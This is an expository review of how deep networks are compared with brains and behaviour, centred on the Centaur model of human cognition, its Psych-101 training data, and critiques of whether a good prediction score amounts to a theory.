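DiCarlo and colleagues have taken up one half of Newell's complaint by asking for one model that covers many tasks, and Bowers and colleagues have taken up the other by asking what method the model uses. Turning controlled experiments into benchmarks could satisfy both, but only if the score depends on how performance differs between conditions. Suppose people identify 90% of both photographs and line drawings. A network that identifies 99% of the photographs and 61% of the drawings averages 80%, which is closer to the human average than a network that identifies 75% of both. But only the second network, like people, identifies drawings as accurately as photographs.

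Another commentary gave an example of how deep networks allow controlled experiments on the effects of learning that nobody could do with children. The commentators had found that a network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories much as people do, while a network trained to classify scenes did not. This suggests that learning to recognise objects may help shape human colour categories, although it can't prove that people acquire them that way.

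In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) found that the mismatch between networks' strategies and people's was getting worse as the networks became larger and more accurate. This limits the finding by Yamins and colleagues, based on much smaller networks, that networks that perform better also predict brain activity better. Linsley and Serre thought that different training could still produce good models of human vision.

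### Different networks with similar scores

Networks with very different designs often score about the same. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared several designs on human brain scans and found that they all did equally well after training and fitting. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a later study with a similar result, in which the variety of a network's training images affected its score more consistently than its design did.

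Defenders can use this as evidence for their explanation. If many networks that learn to recognise objects come to resemble the visual cortex, the task and experience they share with it may have shaped the cortex too. Hard tasks should have this effect more than easy ones, because fewer methods can solve them. Training also seems to affect which layers match which areas. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did, as their order in the brain would suggest. But both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network with the same structure, and in a few of the trained networks, such as those that learned to solve jigsaws.

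Networks with similar scores may go through different steps to recognise objects, which makes it hard to tell from the scores how the cortex does it. Townsend found the same problem with serial and parallel models, on a much smaller scale.

Bowers and colleagues even doubt that object recognition explains the resemblance between networks and brains. Evolution rarely shapes a system for a single purpose, and people also use vision to move around, grasp things and reason about what they see. A network trained only to name objects may therefore have learned to solve a different problem. This objection is weaker against networks that learn from video or by predicting their own input, but their training also differs from a child's experience.

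The linear mapping may also create some of the similarity. If the two-unit network above had a hundred more units, all responding to features that have no effect on the neuron, the mapping could give them weights of zero and the score would stay the same. Testing on new pictures prevents the mapping from just memorising the neuron's responses, but it doesn't lower a network's score for activity that has no counterpart in the brain. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks with more independent patterns of activity predict the visual cortex better, even after allowing for differences in size and training, possibly because the mapping has more patterns to choose from. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) cites research in which linear fitting failed to identify the true model even when the researchers knew which one it was.

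### What a match proves

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstructed how researchers argue from brain data to claims about models. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a model correlates with brain data, it does what people do. When they find that a particular model correlates with brain data, they conclude that it does what people do.

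The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin suspect that nobody really believes its first premise, that if a network correlates with brain data, it sees as people do. Adversarial images show that networks don't see as people do, so the premise would imply that networks don't correlate with brain data, which is false. In practice, researchers still accept the correlation and say that the network needs better training.

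A more plausible premise is that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with brain data. Researchers can then reject a model that doesn't correlate, but concluding that a model must work like a brain because it does correlate is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In an earlier paper, Guest and Martin gave the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock but has no gears.

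A match can make a theory more probable, though Guest and Martin are right that it isn't proof. As with Poldrack's reverse inference, the size of the increase depends on how often networks that work differently from the brain would score just as well. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a network works like the visual cortex, and that 90% of networks that do would get a high score. If 10% of networks that work differently would also get one, a high score raises the probability to 90%. If 80% of them would, it raises the probability only to 53%. Very different networks get similar scores, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for claims about the detailed steps. Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar objection to the fMRI results for Centaur.

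A high score shows that, for the kinds of pictures or sentences tested, a weighted sum of a network's activity can recover much of the information in the measured brain responses. It doesn't show whether the network and the brain get that information by the same steps. It also doesn't solve the mapping problem. Schrimpf and colleagues matched their models with the brain's language network as a whole, and said it was unclear which parts of a model corresponded to which parts of that network.

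For some purposes, this may not matter. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that much of the controversy is about what counts as progress, which depends on the goal. Seminar slides from the Swiss university EPFL (2024) describe controlling activity in people's language areas without surgery, using language models that match the brain well, and suggest that such models could one day guide brain implants. A doctor could use such an implant without knowing whether the model and the brain follow the same steps.

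### Stricter comparisons

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were paying more attention to what a model's score should be compared with. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) says in its subtitle that "prediction scores are not enough" and cites a proposal called the NeuroAI Turing Test, under which a model should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. If recordings from one monkey predict activity in another monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex with a score of 80%, a network that scores 60% fails the test, even if it is the best network available.

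*Only Brains Align with Brains* compares patterns of scores across brain areas. Suppose one person's V4 predicts another person's V4 at 80%, V1 at 50% and IT at 60%. A network layer that predicts all three at 80% passes the simpler test of predicting V4 as well as another person's V4 does. But it doesn't resemble V4, because it predicts V1 and IT too well. As the title suggests, only real brains passed this kind of test.

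Other proposals deal with the flexibility of the mapping. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* bases the kind of mapping used for a network on the mappings needed to predict one animal's brain from another's. A much more flexible mapping could hide real differences between the network and the brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites reverse predictivity, a method that also tries to predict the network's units from the brain. The hundred useless units in the earlier example would do badly on this test, because nothing in the neuron's activity would predict them.

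Researchers usually report the score of a network's best layer. *Neural Functional Alignment Space* (2026) criticises this practice for treating one layer as if it represented the whole network and ignoring how activity changes from layer to layer. Those changes matter most for a theory of how the brain recognises objects.

All these comparisons can still use ordinary pictures and sentences, for which many networks make similar predictions. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) argues for experiments that a wrong model would probably fail, such as swapping the positions of an object's parts. It quotes researchers who think such tests are rare because peer review rewards studies that highlight similarities between networks and people. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested one way to design such tests, by looking for sentences on which the models disagree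 most. If one model predicts a strong brain response to a sentence and another predicts a weak one, at least one will be wrong, even if their previous scores were similar.

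## Centaur and the dispute over prediction and theory, 2024 to 2026

Most of the networks on Brain-Score learned to recognise objects, and researchers compared them with brains and behaviour afterwards. Marcel Binz of the Helmholtz Munich research centre and 39 colleagues instead trained a language model directly on people's choices in psychology experiments. They named it Centaur because it was half human and half Llama, the language model they started from. In *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called it the first foundation model of human cognition. A foundation model is a large general model that can serve many purposes. The revised version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* and described a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards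 a unified theory.

### Turning experiments into text

Llama 3.1 70B, made by Meta, has 70 billion weights and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To train it on behaviour, Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 published experiments as text. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. A slot-machine transcript starts with the instructions and continues with lines such as "You press C and get –8 points". Brackets around the C mark it as the person's choice.

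The fine-tuning left Llama's own weights alone and added a small number of new ones. A layer of the network multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W, and the new weights add a second term:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the method added about 105 million weights, or 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted them to raise the probability the model assigned to people's choices, regardless of how well it predicted the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The researchers stopped after one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

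Orr and colleagues object that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as the data set has choices. Most of those parameters stayed fixed during training, but even the added weights outnumber the choices by about ten to one. A close fit to the training data would therefore prove very little, and the tests that matter use people or experiments outside that data.

### Predicting new people and new experiments

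Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models, including a version of the slot-machine model described earlier. They then tested Centaur on three experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, followed by the corresponding probability, so 0.44 is followed by e^(−0.44), or 0.64.

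| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

Each percentage is the typical probability that a model gave to what people did, not the share of choices it predicted correctly. Small differences accumulate over many choices. Before rounding, Centaur's advantage over the specialised models was about 0.13 per choice in natural log-likelihood, which makes a person's actual sequence of 100 choices more than 400,000 times as probable under Centaur. Among the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, Centaur did better in all but one.

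The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for everyone in the training data, although researchers usually fit such models to each person separately. If some people change their minds quickly after a loss and others slowly, a single learning rate has to be a compromise between them, whereas Centaur receives each person's earlier choices as input and can adjust to them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out this disadvantage in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, although they followed the same procedure to keep their results comparable.

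The "new story" test used the two-step task. In the usual version, a player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure, and each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. If a ship goes to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats rewarded actions will take the same ship again, while one who plans will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. Psych-101 included the spaceship version but not the magic-carpet version used in the test.

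The slot-machine test was a larger change, since Psych-101 had experiments with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model did badly partly because the researchers had fitted its parameters to a two-machine task. Psych-101 had no experiments on logical reasoning at all. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but the researchers had no specialised model to compare it with.

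These results are hard to explain by memorisation of transcripts, and they go beyond what most single-task models attempt. Popov (2023) had argued that a theory of memory should convince people only when it can predict individuals' behaviour in any new memory task without refitting its parameters. Centaur comes closer to that ideal than the specialised models do, in that it needs no refitting. However, Popov was describing a standard for theories, and the main dispute is over whether Centaur is a theory.

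### Response times

Centaur takes no longer to make a hard choice than an easy one, so Binz and colleagues tested it against human response times indirectly. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when their choice is less certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 0.69 when a model gives two options 50% each, and 0.33 when it gives them 90% and 10%. The team calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions for nearly four million responses and used it to predict how long people took to respond.

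A statistical model based on Centaur's entropy accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% when it used Llama's entropy and 77% when it used that of the specialised models. The 2024 version had reported 58%, 40% and 38%. In the later analysis, the researchers took logarithms of both the times and the entropies. Centaur came first in both analyses, but by a smaller margin in the later one.

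Da Pelo and colleagues object that entropy is just another summary of Centaur's choice probabilities, and so adds no information about how long any process takes. That seems right. The result suggests that Centaur can be used to identify which choices people find hard, but ACT-R's prediction that firing a rule takes 50 milliseconds is a stronger claim.

### Simulated participants

In the tests above, Centaur's input always included the person's earlier choices. In an open-loop simulation, Centaur instead receives the instructions and then responds to its own choices and their results. This test is harder, and the choice-repeating model described earlier would fail it.

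Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on the horizon task, in which people play two slot machines after four practice plays that the experimenter chooses for them. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both showed a similar tendency to try a less familiar machine. In the two-step task, the simulated players, like people, included model-free learners, model-based learners and mixtures of the two.

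Namazova and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion on the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and have either one free play or six. With one play left, learning about a machine is useless, so people mostly pick the one that looks better. With six left, they explore more at first and then settle on the better machine. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But when it played by itself, it did not explore more when it had more plays left, and it did not improve as much as people did over the six plays.

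The two teams summarised the simulations differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times. But psychologists designed the task to reveal how people adapt to the number of plays left, so a model's failure to reproduce that adaptation matters more than matching the total.

In a second task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 plays. People usually notice such a swap within several plays. Centaur changed its choices only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had paid out more before the swap until the end. One likely reason is that small biases compound. After Centaur has picked the same machine twenty times, its input looks like the record of a person who always picks that machine, so it predicts more of the same. Namazova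 and colleagues compared Centaur's choices on this task with data from a simulated learner instead of real people, so the result is weaker evidence of exactly how it differs from humans.

Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The player has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model. In simulations, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

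### Memory without a limit

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story in *Science*, describes two of their tests. In a short-term memory test, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, Bowers and colleagues could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

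Every digit stays in Centaur's input while it responds, which explains the memory result. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so Centaur was trained on human performance with lists of ordinary length, but it evidently did not learn a limit that applies to very long ones. Simon's equation for short-term memory, by contrast, derives a limit from how fast words fade from memory and how quickly people can rehearse them.

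Centaur generates reaction times only as numbers in a text. Some transcripts in Psych-101 record how many milliseconds a person took to respond, and Centaur continues them with numbers that are likely given the prompt. An unusual prompt can therefore lead it to generate a reaction time that is impossible for a person. An ACT-R model could not produce such a time without breaking the architecture's timing rules.

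Extreme tests like these count against the developers' claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, but they don't make its predictions about ordinary experiments less accurate.

### Predicting choices without the task

It is also unclear how much Centaur's predictions depend on the task. People tend to repeat their previous choice, or to alternate, whatever an experiment is about. If they repeated their last choice between two buttons 80% of the time, a model using only this tendency would have a misfit of 0.50, which is better than the specialised models' overall average of 0.56.

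In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated information about the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the input contained no information about the task. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when the choice history was missing. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in people's sequences of choices.

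Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had most clearly beaten the specialised models. In one of them, people see a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches and decide whether to plant it in a particular garden. Liu and Ding changed the input in three ways:

- **No instructions:** They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
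- **Misleading instructions:** They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur mostly ignored it and again beat the specialised models on all four.
- **Choices only:** They deleted everything except the person's choices, such as J, J, I, J. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The third test is good evidence that it can use such cues, because a list of letters contains nothing about trees or gardens. The first test is weaker evidence, because the record of a trial might show that the person rejected a leafy tree and would have earned 50 points by accepting it, which is enough to work out most of the task.

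The misleading instructions to always press J are a poor test of understanding. Centaur's task is to predict what a person did, and the record showed that the person often pressed the other button. Anyone reading that record would conclude that the person wasn't following the instructions, and would be right not to predict J every time.

Centaur also did significantly better with the original input than with any of the altered versions, so its performance depended partly on the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the work had shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the broader programme. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about it when the article appeared.

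Centaur's predictions can still be accurate when it uses this shortcut, because people do have habits. But a psychologist who built a specialised model to explain how people judge trees may have left out button-pressing habits on purpose. Centaur can therefore predict responses better than that model without containing a better account of how people judge trees.

### Other language models on the two-step task

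Da Pelo and colleagues used their LAPITHS framework to test whether language models without Centaur's training could do as well as Centaur on the two-step task. They gave five general language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a file about the task and asked each for 150 answers to every decision. They used the share of answers that matched the human choice as the model's probability for that choice.

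The misfits ranged from 0.54 for the best model to 0.58 for the worst, compared with Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. But the file also listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which neither the human players nor Centaur could know before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, their misfits rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that random guessing would produce. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

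Their main argument doesn't depend on this experiment. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine by a theory of how people work because the machine's output matches people's. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but flapping wings don't explain how an aeroplane stays up. Similarly, Centaur's simulated players may look model-based without planning a route to a planet. In Pylyshyn's terms, this would be weak equivalence without strong equivalence.

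Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur on how closely its mechanisms match those that people use in the two-step task, according to the standard theory. They gave a third of the weight to updating values after each reward and a third to planning with the chances of reaching each planet. They split the rest between keeping information in mind and having a limited memory. Centaur got credit only for keeping information in mind, so it scored 0.17, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance.

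The low score for memory limits is hard to dispute, but the zero for planning is less secure. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it because Centaur has no explicit table of the chances of reaching each planet. A network could represent those chances across many units, as Smolensky's network represented John without a unit for him. Checking whether Centaur does this would require examining its internal activity during the task.

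### Comparisons with brain scans

Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans. They took fMRI recordings of 94 people doing the two-step task, fitted a separate linear mapping for each person and brain region, and tested each mapping on a part of the recording they had not used for fitting. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity peaked at about 0.37. Centaur consistently did better than Llama, even though Centaur had not been trained on brain data.

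A second test used scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Training on experiments improved the correlation by an average of only 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. The researchers mainly wanted to check that the training had not worsened Llama's match with the brain, and the result suggests it had not.

Orr and colleagues think the first test shows only that Centaur's activity contains slightly more useful information about the task than Llama's does. A person's brain has to register what they chose and whether they won, and so does any model that predicts their next choice well. Brain activity and model activity would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the brain and the model used this information in completely different ways.

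Da Pelo and colleagues also asked three general language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision, after giving them one example. The results had correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real scans. These figures aren't comparable to Centaur's 0.37, which depended on predicting changes in activity within each region. If three regions typically have activity levels of 5, 2 and 1, a model that repeats those numbers every time will correlate almost perfectly with a scan showing 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1, but it can't predict when any region will become more active.

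Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not comparable and that their models may mostly have reproduced the example. They still take the result as a warning that a high correlation can be easy to get. The warning is reasonable, but it applies more to their own measure than to the one Binz and colleagues used.

### Can there be a theory without mechanisms?

Orr and colleagues accept that a model able to predict behaviour in any domain would be an important step towards a unified theory. They argue that Centaur is not a step towards one, because it proposes no mechanisms of cognition. They call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

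They argue in part that Centaur's method rules out too little. The same network, trained on invented people who remember long lists better than short ones, would probably learn to predict them too. Binz and colleagues had some evidence that the finished model predicts humans specifically. In a study of economic games, people had predicted other people's choices better than those of an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for humans and 35% for the artificial player. But this result reflects what Centaur learned from human data, so it doesn't show that the method would have failed on any other data.

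Orr and colleagues also ask what anyone would have concluded if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault might have been in the data, the fine-tuning, the network's design, or any of its billions of weights. Centaur did fail the card-sorting test, for example, but that doesn't refute any particular claim about how people find and drop rules, because Centaur isn't based on one.

The two sides also disagree about how well Centaur meets Newell's criteria. According to Orr and colleagues, the Centaur paper's supplementary material described the model as the first to satisfy most of the criteria in the Newell Test. Orr and colleagues gave it an unqualified yes on only one of the twelve, using language. They said yes to using vast knowledge, but added that "data" or "information" might be a better word. They also said yes to coping with the unexpected, but found this hard to judge without evidence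 independent of the training. They said no to flexible behaviour, a sense of self and being realisable in the brain, and denied that Centaur learns in the usual sense, since its weights no longer change.

That last judgement depends on what counts as learning. Centaur's predictions change as wins and losses accumulate in its input, which is a kind of learning within one session, but it can't carry anything over to the next. The overall grade also comes from a team that includes Christian Lebiere, who had helped to create both ACT-R and the test. Orr and colleagues' stronger complaint is that none of the models Centaur was compared with came from a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R or Soar, although these were the existing attempts at a unified theory.

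Binz and colleagues are more cautious in their *Nature* article than their critics sometimes suggest. They compare their tests to 16 of the cognitive decathlons Vere had proposed, and say Centaur won them all. But they also say the next step should be to translate the model into a unified theory, which implies that it isn't one yet.

### Zenon's demon

In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (August 2026), Orr, Cranford and colleagues went further and argued that Centaur performs only one task. They define a model as domain-general if it performs well on tasks with different structures. They then imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can describe any task perfectly and tell whether two descriptions are the same. A description includes the instructions, the agent's goals and the procedure the agent uses.

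Suppose the demon watches Centaur choose between four slot machines. Centaur receives a series of tokens, passes them through its network and outputs another token. The environment adds that token to the series, and the cycle repeats. In a memory experiment, the demon sees the same process with different words at the start, so it would judge all 12,720 pairs of experiments in Psych-101 to be identical. In every experiment, Centaur receives the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues.

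Orr and colleagues don't apply this argument to Soar, but doing so is a useful check on it. Soar runs the same decision cycle in every task. A demon that described only this cycle would see no difference between choosing a pitch and reading a sentence, so by the same reasoning Soar would perform only one task.

A defender of Soar could reply that the demon should also describe the rules and problem spaces, which do differ between baseball and language. That is fair, but the demon must then describe Centaur in the same detail. The instructions for a memory experiment may activate different parts of the network from those for a slot machine, and so produce a different procedure. Passing tokens through a network is Centaur's equivalent of Soar's decision cycle, and a system with one fixed cycle may still run many procedures.

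The argument therefore counts against Soar too, unless the demon uses a finer description for Soar than for Centaur. It also fits badly with Newell's aim of using the same mechanisms for every task. But Soar's modellers write the rules for each task, so anyone can check that the procedures differ. Nobody has identified the corresponding procedures in Centaur, and its developers would need to do so before claiming that it models many different cognitive processes.

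The comparison with reading a story is also partly justified, because a person in a reaction-time experiment sees a light and moves a finger, whereas Centaur receives a sentence about it. In 2025, Orr and colleagues suggested giving people the same transcripts as Centaur and asking them to fill in the missing responses. If people then behaved differently from participants in the original experiment, the written version would not be the same task even for humans. Orr and colleagues had no data on this. The difference matters less for experiments that consist mostly of text and numbers, such as choices between written gambles.

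### From Centaur to a readable model

Binz and colleagues' best answer to the charge that Centaur explains nothing is a case study in which they used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. Experts 1 to 4 were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. For example, experts 1 and 4 might like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B.

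The original study covered three strategies. One adds up the ratings with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, another weights them equally, and both favour B. The third, called take-the-best, follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently, so it favours A.

Binz and colleagues first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, and asked it to explain what people were doing. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds two for each free parameter. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three original strategies but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

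They then used scientific regret minimisation, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths had published in 2020. When a simple model fails to predict a choice, the person may have pressed the wrong button. But if a more powerful model predicted that choice, the simple one probably missed a pattern. Training the powerful model normally takes a large data set, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so they used Centaur, which was already trained.

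The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage over DeepSeek-R1's rule. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert, like product A in the example. This suggested that people don't use the best expert only for ties. The new model therefore mixes the two strategies:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

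Take-the-best gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1.125 and B scores 0.875. The model multiplies this score by σ and adds the number of positive ratings, 2 for A and 3 for B, multiplied by 1 − σ. If σ is 0.9, the totals are 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so the model favours A, but if σ is 0.5, it favours B. Fitting σ to each person lowered the AIC to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

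This result supports the idea that an opaque model can lead researchers to a readable one. It also suggests that specialised models can match Centaur once researchers fit them to individuals. But the evidence is limited. The researchers used only participants from the test set, probably fewer than ten, since that set normally held 10% of an experiment's participants. They also scored the new model on the same data they had used to devise it.

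Binz and colleagues' conclusion that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings is also open to question. When σ is 0.9, their mixture gives exactly the same predictions as adding up the ratings with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The data count against the particular weights in the original study, but they can't show whether people combine two strategies or use one set of weights. The two accounts are weakly equivalent, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as eye movements or response times.

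### Machines that propose theories

The use of DeepSeek-R1 in the case study is part of a wider effort to automate cognitive science. In a 2025 preprint, Milena Rmus, Binz's co-author Eric Schulz and three others proposed using language models to generate computational models of cognition. Language models can suggest many hypotheses quickly, but in the case study people still chose one promising explanation from several, turned it into a formula, and worked out how to repair it.

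Binz and colleagues also want researchers to use Centaur to simulate experiments before running them on people, for example to find the design with the largest effect. The results of Namazova and colleagues count against this use, because a simulated participant that doesn't show the horizon effect could lead researchers to drop an experiment that would have worked. Scientific regret minimisation is a safer use, since it needs only predictions based on people's real choices, and Centaur makes these well. Researchers still have to check that a pattern concerns the task rather than a habit of pressing the same button again.

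Among Centaur's critics, Bowers and colleagues call Psych-101 a valuable resource, and Orr and colleagues praise the way it puts so many experiments into one format. But most of its data are about learning and decision-making, and its sample is heavily skewed towards people from rich Western countries. Binz and colleagues plan to add more data on language and social psychology, as well as information about participants such as their age and personality. They also want to move beyond text to allow experiments that depend on pictures or sounds.

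They have two further plans that bear more directly on mechanisms. One is to examine Centaur's internal activity for hypotheses about how people represent information, which researchers could then test in new experiments. The other is to train networks with different designs from scratch on Psych-101 and compare how well they fit the data, for instance to see which design works more like human memory. This could rule out designs that predict badly, but designs that predict equally well would need further tests to tell them apart, as Townsend's serial and parallel models did.
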